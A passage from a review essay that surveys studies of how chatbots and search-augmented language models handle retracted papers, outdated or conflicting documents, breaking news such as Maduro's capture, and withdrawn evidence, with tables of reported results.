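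Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested all three kinds of behaviour together. Between June and September 2025 they gave nine free tools five prompts about each of 15 retracted papers, and asked each prompt twice. The papers were the ten most-cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted. The first two prompts asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles, the third asked for a summary of the paper, and the last two asked whether it was retracted and why.

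| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

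The last three tools are products for researchers, and none of them handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on databases that their makers do not regularly update with retractions, but did not test this.

Fifteen papers are too few to rank the general chatbots, since a score of 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 75%. The gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is harder to explain by chance, because the chatbots succeeded in 36 of 90 tests and the research tools in none of 45.

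The scoring also hides some differences. A tool passed the overview questions if it did not mention the retracted paper, whether it had excluded the paper or failed to find it. One of the 15 papers was the Mediterranean diet trial, so a tool that recommended its findings may have been relying on the corrected version. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong because it did not mention the retraction. That seems right, since many papers that have not been retracted have also been heavily criticized.

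Some toolmakers have improved their handling of retractions. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers that Gu's group had used in an earlier study. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then began using retraction data from publishers, data services, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. In a repeat of the test in August, it cited only five. Labenbacher and colleagues list the version of Consensus they tested as July 2025, so their result may predate the change.

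Of the other companies, Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted and was still adding other sources. Ai2 acknowledged that its tool did not automatically detect retracted papers, and Perplexity said it does not claim to be completely accurate. No list will catch every retraction. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive because accurate records have to be made by hand.

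Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or flag them clearly, while general chatbots should usually flag them, since people also ask about retracted papers for historical reasons. Both approaches need data on which papers have been retracted. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system cannot give retracted evidence less weight if nothing in its context marks it as retracted. Silently excluding a paper also doesn't help a user who has already relied on it. It would be better to keep the paper out of the evidence for new claims but mention the retraction whenever a user names the paper or repeats its finding.

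### How old the tested models are

Most of these tests describe models that are no longer current. The ages below run from each model's first release.

| Model | Released | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 31 months |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 30 months |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 29 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 24 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 23 months |
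| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 22 months |
| Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 and GPT OSS 120B | August 2025 | 16 months |

The research tools are harder to date, because their makers can change the model, the database or the search method without changing the product's name. Metze's chatbots are from April and July 2025, so they are at least 16 months old.

There is little evidence about the models of late 2026. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. When asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a protein that regulates immune responses, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation"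 to use. The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 because of falsified data.

McIntosh and Agrawal do not give the model's version. Two examples also cannot show how often this happens, especially because McIntosh and Agrawal were writing about the problem and had reason to pick cases where ChatGPT failed. But the examples show that the problem still existed then, even for a retraction more than nine years old.

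### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Chatbots have failed on the biggest news story of the day as well as on retracted papers. Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the capture on social media hours after the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported that day.

Within hours of Maduro's capture, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro had not been captured. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google did not make the same mistake.

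Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's training data does not cover events after its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, 16 months before the capture.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which produced the CJR article, disputed this explanation. On 5 January its staff gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search.

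Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. An automatic routing system uses the question and its context to decide whether the model should answer from stored knowledge or search first. Companies do not disclose exactly how their routing works. The system can fail by treating a question about today's events as one that stored knowledge can answer. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a different reason for its wrong answer, telling Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

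A single repeat two days later cannot prove the Tow Center's explanation. By then there was far more coverage, OpenAI could have changed the routing, and the two testers' accounts may have had different settings. But two competitors answered correctly on the first morning, so the information was available. Perplexity's account also describes a routing decision, although it comes from the company itself. This evidence makes routing the most likely cause.

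The disagreement over "expected behavior" is partly about whether to judge the model or the whole product. A model without search could not have known about the capture, so its ignorance was to be expected. But customers use the whole product, and these companies advertise that theirs can search for current information. The Tow Center argues that failing to search for a straightforward question about the news is therefore "a product defect", and that Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past shifts responsibility to users. The Tow Center has the better argument, because users cannot see what triggers a search and only the company can fix the triggers.

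Routing matters just as much for retracted papers. The request "Summarise this 2015 paper" gives no sign that the answer may have changed, yet the journal may have retracted the paper last week. A router triggered only by words such as "today" or "latest" would not start a search. A better rule would be to search when the probability that the stored answer is out of date, multiplied by the harm of giving it, outweighs the effort of searching. Checking a DOI against a list of retractions takes little effort, so by this rule a system should do it almost every time it relies on a paper.

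### "I have no record of this" and "this did not happen"

Even if ChatGPT had good reason not to search, it had no right to say that the capture had not happened. It could have truthfully said that its information ended in September 2024 and that it had no record of the event, which would have let the user know to look elsewhere. The Tow Center worries that confident denials may instead persuade users that they have fallen for a hoax.

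A system that says "I have no record of this" is making a claim about itself, so it needs to establish what it has checked and how recent that information is. To say "This did not happen", which is a claim about the world, it needs either evidence against the event or a search that would almost certainly have found the event if it were real.

For a missing record as evidence against an event, the likelihood ratio is

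*P*(no record | it did not happen) / *P*(no record | it happened)

A model whose data ended in September 2024 would have no record of an event in January 2026, whether or not the event happened. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and so is their ratio, which means the missing record is not evidence for or against the event.

A search can do better. Starting from even odds, a system that requires 95% confidence needs a ratio of at least 19 before it denies the event, so its search must miss no more than about one in 19 real events of this kind. Several hours after the announcement of a president's capture, a search of major news sites would easily meet that standard. It might not in the first few minutes, and it would not for a decision by a small town's council.

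Perplexity's answer shows that adding a date is not always enough. Its statement that Maduro was president in late 2025 was true and compatible with his capture in January. But its denial that any invasion had taken place was not limited to 2025, so the date did not justify it.

Sometimes a system has grounds to deny part of what a user has heard. After Maduro's capture, fake photographs of him in custody circulated, and EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to confirm that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. A chatbot that had read this could flatly say that those pictures were fake, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the capture was fake too, since the White House had confirmed it.

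The same distinction applies to retractions. Many of the offline models in Thelwall's test answered that a paper had not been retracted, and explained that its title and abstract did not mention a retraction. That supports only "I have no record of a retraction", which the yes-or-no format did not allow. A search of Retraction Watch's database by DOI is much better evidence, but the database is incomplete and new notices appear all the time, so a system that finds nothing should say which database it checked and when.

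## Controlled experiments with outdated documents

A search can also return an outdated document. To test how a system handles one, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they choose the documents, change one thing about them and see whether the answer changes. Tests of chatbots in ordinary use reveal little about this, because the testers seldom know which pages the chatbot read.

### One outdated recommendation

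Ahmed and colleagues built their experiments on 317 reversals that they had checked against official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each reversal has a question, a current answer, an answer that used to be correct, and one document supporting each answer. The researchers first put the question to a model without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated document in the prompt. Their first measure, *P*, is the share of correct answers that the outdated document overturned:

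*P* = (answers that became wrong with the document) / (answers that were correct without it)

Questions that the model got wrong unaided don't count, so *P* measures the damage done by the document and leaves out gaps in stored knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered 64 of the medical questions correctly by itself and got 58 of those wrong after reading the outdated document, which makes *P* 91%. Larger models were not reliably safer:

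| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Each document was a single line giving a year and a recommendation, under a heading that called it the most current documentation. The prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model already knew. A model that obeys such an instruction is doing what the developer asked, so these rates partly measure obedience. Ahmed and colleagues therefore varied the heading and the instruction separately on medical questions:

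| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, instruction to follow | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, instruction to follow | 76% | 66% |

The first row is the best measure of misplaced trust, because its prompt included no assurance that the document was reliable. Even with that prompt, the models lost about a third of their correct answers. The other rows still matter in practice, because a company that tells its chatbot to answer from its help pages is giving it a similar instruction.

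In June 2026 the team also tested GPT-5.5, a much stronger OpenAI model. It answered 92–100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the subject, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). Outdated documents also overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but these samples are too small for close comparison. The researchers did not vary the instruction for GPT-5.5 as they did for the two small models, so the 89% might fall a long way with a neutral prompt.

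When given the up-to-date document instead, six open models gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions. Each model also corrected 97–100% of the answers it had got wrong without a document. These results do not by themselves show good judgement, because four of the models also followed most of the outdated medical documents. A model that simply repeated whatever the document recommended would answer every question correctly with the up-to-date documents and incorrectly with the outdated ones.

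### The same document on two dates

The current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might treat them differently because of their content rather than their age. For 50 reversals with a clear official end date, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document, question and answer options identical and changed only the stated date of the user's question. A note on *Chevron* deference, for example, would support the right answer to a question asked in 2023 but the wrong answer to the same question in 2025.

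Their second measure, *G*, is the change in a model's reliance on the document once the document has expired:

*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(expired)

Here *R* is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. It would be 1 for a model that always noticed the expiry and 0 for one that ignored the date. Some prompts gave only the dates. Others also stated, in a sentence or a small table, when the recommendation stopped applying.

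| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals when given dates alone, but on 47 to 50 when the end of validity was stated.

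Dates alone often don't show whether evidence still applies. A 2015 guideline may still be in force in 2025, and a reader who knows only those two years cannot tell. A model could switch correctly only if it had learned of the change in training. The date-only test therefore cannot separate poor reasoning from lack of information, though Ahmed and colleagues read the first result as a failure to work out from dates whether evidence still applies. The second result is easier to interpret because the prompt states when a recommendation ended, so the model only has to compare two dates. The large models almost always managed this. Gracia's labels for corrected EU laws had a similar effect.

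The practical difficulty is getting the end date. A 2015 guideline cannot include its own end date, because nobody writing it could have known when a later committee would withdraw it. Somebody has to add the date afterwards, in a record that the retrieval system passes to the model along with the text, as some prototypes do.

To check that the question date causes the switch, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the words giving that date in the "still valid" prompt and inserted it at the same place in the "expired" prompt. In Qwen 72B, this moved the model's preference between the two answers by 23.08 units on a logarithmic scale, compared with 23.07 when the date itself was changed. In Llama 70B, the figures were 7.82 and 7.78. Copying the state around the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by at most 0.04.

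Some of the components that carried this effect also helped the models compare ordinary dates and judge whether a number passed a threshold, so the models seem to treat expiry as another comparison. The researchers tested each model only on questions where it already switched correctly, using up to 20 per model. The tests therefore help explain how the models succeed, but not why they fail with dates alone.

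A model can also label a document uncertain and follow it anyway. When the team asked Qwen 7B to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, it labelled 86 of the 87 current ones current and 76 of the 87 outdated ones uncertain. In another prompt, the team instructed it to follow the document. Of the 49 questions that it could answer unaided and whose outdated document it had labelled uncertain, it got 36 wrong. The label would have justified a qualified answer or another search. Asking a model about a document's status is of little use unless the system makes the final answer depend on the reply.

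### Finding the step that failed

Ahmed and colleagues chose each model's documents for it. A system that searches for itself can also fail by asking for the wrong thing or by not finding the right page. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separate these causes with a set of tests called TREK. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks and put them to 13 models with and without web search. Six of the results were:

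| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |

The gain for GPT-5.4 depended on OpenAI's own search tool. With outside tools, it scored 41.0% (Tavily) and 36.1% (DuckDuckGo), both lower than its score without search.

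The researchers then traced the wrong answers of the two leading models:

1. They checked whether the search had returned the pages that contain the answer, or other pages with the same information.
2. If it had not, a second model judged the search queries. Poor queries count as a failure before retrieval, and good queries as a failure of retrieval.
3. Whatever the search had returned, the tested model answered again from the correct pages alone. If it still failed, it had misread the evidence.
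4. If it succeeded, it answered once more from the correct pages mixed with the pages from its original search. If it now failed, the other pages had misled it.

One wrong answer can therefore involve both a search failure and a reasoning failure. GPT-5.4 misread the evidence or was misled in 89% of its failures, and did not find the evidence in 28%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. Conflicting pages caused most of the reasoning failures, although misreading became more common on the harder questions.

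Judging from the percentages and significance tests, these figures are based on only 18 failures by GPT-5.4 and 26 by Gemini. Of the 144 questions, 64 came from SealQA, a benchmark whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. Such questions probably bring up more misleading pages than ordinary ones do, so conflicting pages may be a smaller problem for most users.

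Before counting a model's answer as wrong, Hu and colleagues had to check the benchmarks' answer keys. In 76% of the errors they found in the keys, the correct answer had changed since the key was written. In another 10%, the cited page no longer supported the answer. Answer keys therefore need dates and rechecking as much as a chatbot's answers do.

### Why the newest page can be wrong

If older pages mislead models, an obvious remedy is to prefer newer ones. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one up-to-date and two outdated documents per question, ranked by the formula

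score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions superseding something

In four tests, covering two models on law and medicine, the formula lowered the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone, but the rate stayed above 50% in every test. This is a small gain for a rule that gives half the weight to recency. One possible reason is that the formula scales each document's year against the oldest and newest in the whole index. If the index covers 20 years, a document that is two years newer gains only 0.05 in its score, which a modest difference in similarity can cancel. When documents had no dates, the improvement shrank to 4 points at most, and results in one test got slightly worse. When the dates were wrong, the system never selected the up-to-date document.

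Penalising pages more heavily for age also makes correct ones harder to find. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Penalising older versions cut the chance of an outdated version appearing in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but also cut the chance of finding a correct one from 87% to 70%.

The newest version of a document can also be a poor source for a question about the past. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. On questions that Llama 3 8B could answer unaided, it still answered correctly 85% of the time after reading a version of the Wikipedia page from soon after the year in question, but only 78% of the time after reading the latest version. When the system first extracted the facts into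 records with timestamps, accuracy was 92%.

Models may favour newer documents without being told to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding invented publication dates to passages and asking seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the ranking, in one case by 95 places, although only the dates had changed. Larger models favoured newer dates less strongly.

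Hu and colleagues point out that two earlier benchmarks, including HoH, reward this habit. Nearly all their misleading documents are older than the correct one, so a model can do well by always picking the newest. TREK's second benchmark uses four kinds of misleading document. For a question about who has won the Album of the Year award most often, they might be:

- an outdated page from before February 2024, which says that the engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins;
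- an off-topic page from 2026, which says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists;
- a republished page, which repeats the old claim about the tie under a 2026 date;
- a false page dated 2026, which says that John Hanes holds the record with six.

Each of the last three could be the newest page in the results, and each would give the wrong answer. The researchers gave three models the correct pages together with up to 20 misleading ones:

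| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Correct and outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Correct, outdated and off-topic | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All kinds, with web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| All kinds, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages did the least damage, partly because the prompt told the models to put conflicting values in date order and choose the latest relevant one. The same instruction favours an outdated page with a new date, so it probably caused some of the fall in the last two rows.

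The models also relied heavily on where a page seemed to come from. The republished and false pages had addresses on invented sites with names like "totally real news". Swapping these addresses with those of the correct pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3 points.

Asking the models to discard irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy documents in a separate step before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8 27B's from 43.1% to 59.0% when the addresses were visible. Only the filtering prompt mentioned untrustworthy information, so that warning may explain some of the improvement.

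When the addresses are hidden, a wrong answer is less clearly the model's fault. Two annotators checked 30 questions and could still identify the right answer to each, but Hu and colleagues accept that this may not hold for the rest. If a careful reader cannot tell which page is true, a system has no right to assert either value and should report the conflict. The prompt asked for a final answer with no explanation, so a model that followed it could not report a conflict.

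### Handing over a page and leaving the model to find it

Models followed the up-to-date document in nearly every trial by Ahmed and colleagues, yet the best system in TREK got 30% of the questions wrong with access to the whole web. These results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Ahmed and colleagues gave models one line that stated the answer, told them to follow it, and included no competing document. A searching system has to find the right page, open it, prefer it to older pages and work out what it implies. The last step alone can be hard, since GPT-5.4 mini missed 29% of TREK's questions even when given only the correct pages.

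Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested directly how much depends on finding and opening the page. They took 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked three models whether each still played for the former club. The table shows how often each model wrongly agreed, leaving out empty replies:

| What the model had | Gemma 4 31B | GPT OSS 20B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
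| No documents | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt almost eliminated the errors for Gemma and GPT OSS. Qwen3 8B still made mistakes with the page in its prompt, and it agreed with the outdated claim far more often after searching than with no documents.

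In all 14 of its failures with search results, Gemma opened no pages and relied on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each title. Across the sports questions in the main study, 72% of the result lists had a snippet naming the current club and 70% had one naming the old club, so at least 42% had both.

Walters and colleagues also tested a commercial product, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search, which opened no page in 53.6% of its searches. On 8 August 2026, they asked Luna whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site.

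With search, Luna nevertheless judged 97.5% of claims correctly when it gave a verdict, compared with 55.7% without search. The 89% that Ahmed and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 in medicine is therefore a poor guide to how often a product gives outdated answers, which also depends on how often its search leaves the model with only outdated documents. If this happened for 2% of the medical questions that a model could otherwise answer, and 89% of those answers then went wrong, the product would lose about 1.8% of its correct answers. A test that always supplies one outdated document cannot measure how often this happens, or show whether the product would have searched again, found a second source or run under different instructions.

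Luna may make more mistakes in ordinary conversation than it did in the experiment, because most of the experiment's prompts required a fixed answer line. In a check without search, this requirement lowered Luna's agreement with false claims by 17.5 points. Luna is also the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the others may behave differently.

Across all the models that worked from the same search results, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had read only snippets, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that difference, but the experiment with the athletes suggests that reading the page also helps. A system that has seen only a snippet can say that a search result describes Chriss as chief executive, but it should open a page recent enough to show whether he has left before it says that he holds the job.

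## Controlled experiments in which supporting evidence is withdrawn

Support withdrawal takes away a reason for an answer without supplying a new answer. A retraction notice does this, unlike a page that names PayPal's new chief executive. The system then has to work out whether its remaining evidence still justifies the claim. To test whether models can do this, researchers ask a question, withdraw part of the evidence and ask again.

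### The candidate who loses priority

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) reports such tests on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The correct answer is B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement that B has priority and repeat the question. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. If A had priority instead, withdrawing that statement should change the answer from A to B.

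The models got almost every answer right before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also tried a version in which the models wrote a brief reason before answering:

| Model | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasons | Should change, with reasons |
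|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
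| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Average | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |

The usual mistake was to treat the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason not to choose B. A model that always ruled out the candidate who had lost priority, and picked the better of the other two, would score 0% when the answer should stay and 100% when it should change. OLMo 3 7B came very close to those scores. A model could therefore get a near-perfect score in the "should change" column without comparing all the candidates' scores again.

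Some of the written reasons contain the mistake. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the most points, 837. Gemma 3 12B and 27B stated the rule correctly but then chose candidate X for having "the highest score at 774".

Logic puzzles gave similar results. One example states that blue people are quiet, that kind people are quiet, and that Anne is both blue and kind. If the experimenters withdraw "Anne is blue", it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind. Doyle's truth maintenance program would find this second justification because it records every one. On puzzles of this type, the models were right 28.6% of the time when the answer should stay the same and 42.3% when it should become "unknown". They had answered only 52.7% correctly before any withdrawal, so weak reasoning explains some of these errors. On another set of logic puzzles, the corresponding figures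 were 30.9% and 81.3%, a wider gap, as we would expect from models that tend to say "unknown" after any withdrawal.

A few answers went further and treated the loss of support as disproof. In one puzzle, the withdrawal removed all support for a statement, so the right answer was "unknown". Qwen3 32B wrote that the statement could not be derived, but then answered "false". This is the same mistake as taking the retraction of a trial as proof that the treatment doesn't work.

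### Reasons, instructions and training

Writing a reason first raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should stay the same. It helped Qwen3 14B greatly, but it made Gemma 3 4B overcorrect, keeping the old answer in nearly every case where it should and also in many where it should not.

Telling the models how to reconsider did much less. Park and colleagues gave five of the models instructions such as "keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supports it". On the priority task, this raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, and the average gain across all four tasks was 3.2 points. With general advice to answer carefully, which didn't mention the remaining evidence, the corresponding gains were 7.0 and 1.4 points. Most of the benefit on the priority task may therefore have come from asking the models to be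 careful.

Training helped far more on the task it covered than on other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models on correct answers to withdrawal questions. On the priority task, accuracy on questions where the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 44.5 points, with Qwen3 14B going from 17.1% to 99.8%. But the models trained on priority gained only 2.0 to 6.0 points on average on the other three tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8 points on one set of logic puzzles. The models seem to have mainly learned the priority task. A developer who wants a chatbot to handle retracted trials should probably train and test it on retracted trials.

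These tasks are also much tidier than a medical literature. The prompt contains all the evidence, a rule settles the answer, and the experimenters say exactly what they are withdrawing. Qwen3 32B had almost mastered the priority task, but on the easier of the two sets of logic puzzles it was right in only 40.8% of the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. When it gave reasons, it was right in 62.6% of them. The study did not include the large commercial models of late 2026, so the 46.7% is not an estimate of how often they make this mistake.

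### Adding a condition

Belief-R, a dataset from 2024, was an early test of whether language models know when to revise a conclusion and when to keep it. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, based it on an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. The model first reads two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
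- She has an essay to finish.

Suppose people read two premises, "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write." They should conclude that she will study late in the library. If they then read "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", most become unsure, because the library might be closed. If the third premise is instead "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", most keep the conclusion, since textbooks are just another reason to go.

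The dataset has 1,074 questions where the model should revise its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. The overall score is the unweighted average of accuracy on the two groups. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, and the best scored about 50%. A model that never revised would also score 50%, with 0% on the first group and 100% on the second. Most of the smaller models revised almost nothing, and models that were better at revising were generally worse at keeping conclusions.

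One objection is that the models that kept the conclusion were logically correct. The first two premises still entail that she will study late, regardless of the third premise, about the library, and the question asked what "necessarily had to follow". Wilie and colleagues took the correct answer from human annotators and kept only the questions on which at least four out of five agreed. The low scores therefore partly reflect a difference between strict logic and how people ordinarily understand such sentences. The priority task avoids this problem because its rule is unambiguous.

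The smaller models in Belief-R mostly held on to conclusions, whereas half the models on the priority task usually gave them up. This may be because Belief-R adds a sentence and leaves the model to notice that it matters, while Park and colleagues announce a withdrawal, which may suggest that the answer should change. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) found both failures in one test. After small edits to the premises of logic problems, small models kept their old answers in some cases and became uncertain in others.

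### Memories that a later remark overturns

An assistant that remembers its users has to notice such changes over months of conversation. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and says nothing about cycling. The researchers buried both remarks among unrelated conversations, up to about 150,000 tokens (fragments of text) in all, and asked three kinds of question:

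- whether the old information still holds ("Does the user still commute by cycling?");
- a request that wrongly assumes it does, such as one for a bike maintenance plan on the grounds that the user cycles daily;
- a request that mentions neither remark but depends on the current situation ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, such as which city the user lives in. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another.

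| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old information hold? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Request that assumes it does | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Request that depends on the current situation | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any model without a special memory system, 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The makers of these commercial models do not publish their sizes. The open models whose names give a size ranged from 9 to 70 billion parameters. The best open model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 31.3%.

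The second row of the table is the most relevant to retracted papers. A user who asks "Since this supplement lowers blood pressure, how much should I take?" is assuming the outdated claim is true. Gemini could usually say that a memory was out of date when asked directly, but it usually went along with a request that assumed the memory was still correct.

The researchers found that LightMem, a memory system running on the older GPT-4o mini, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the requests with a false assumption, but still gave a wrong answer to 99% of those. Developers have since built memory systems to address this problem, including *PACMI* (2026) and *TRACE* (2026).

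Some scenarios require more confidence than the evidence supports. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later describes finding a bark scorpion in their boot after it came indoors to escape the dry heat. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday, so a sensible assistant would ask.

Larger models are not always better at discarding outdated information. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by giving them a stored note naming one meeting room and a current calendar entry naming another. The smallest model followed the outdated note 19% of the time, and the largest never did. When the researchers made the note look as current as they could, partly by dating it later than the calendar entry, the smallest followed it 63% of the time and the largest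 every time. The false date misled the larger models more because they read the dates correctly. The record was as much at fault as the model, since a later date is normally a good reason to trust a note.

### When models take back their own answers

A model can also have grounds to withdraw an answer without receiving new evidence. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that each model contradicted in this way, put them back into the conversation and let the model continue writing.

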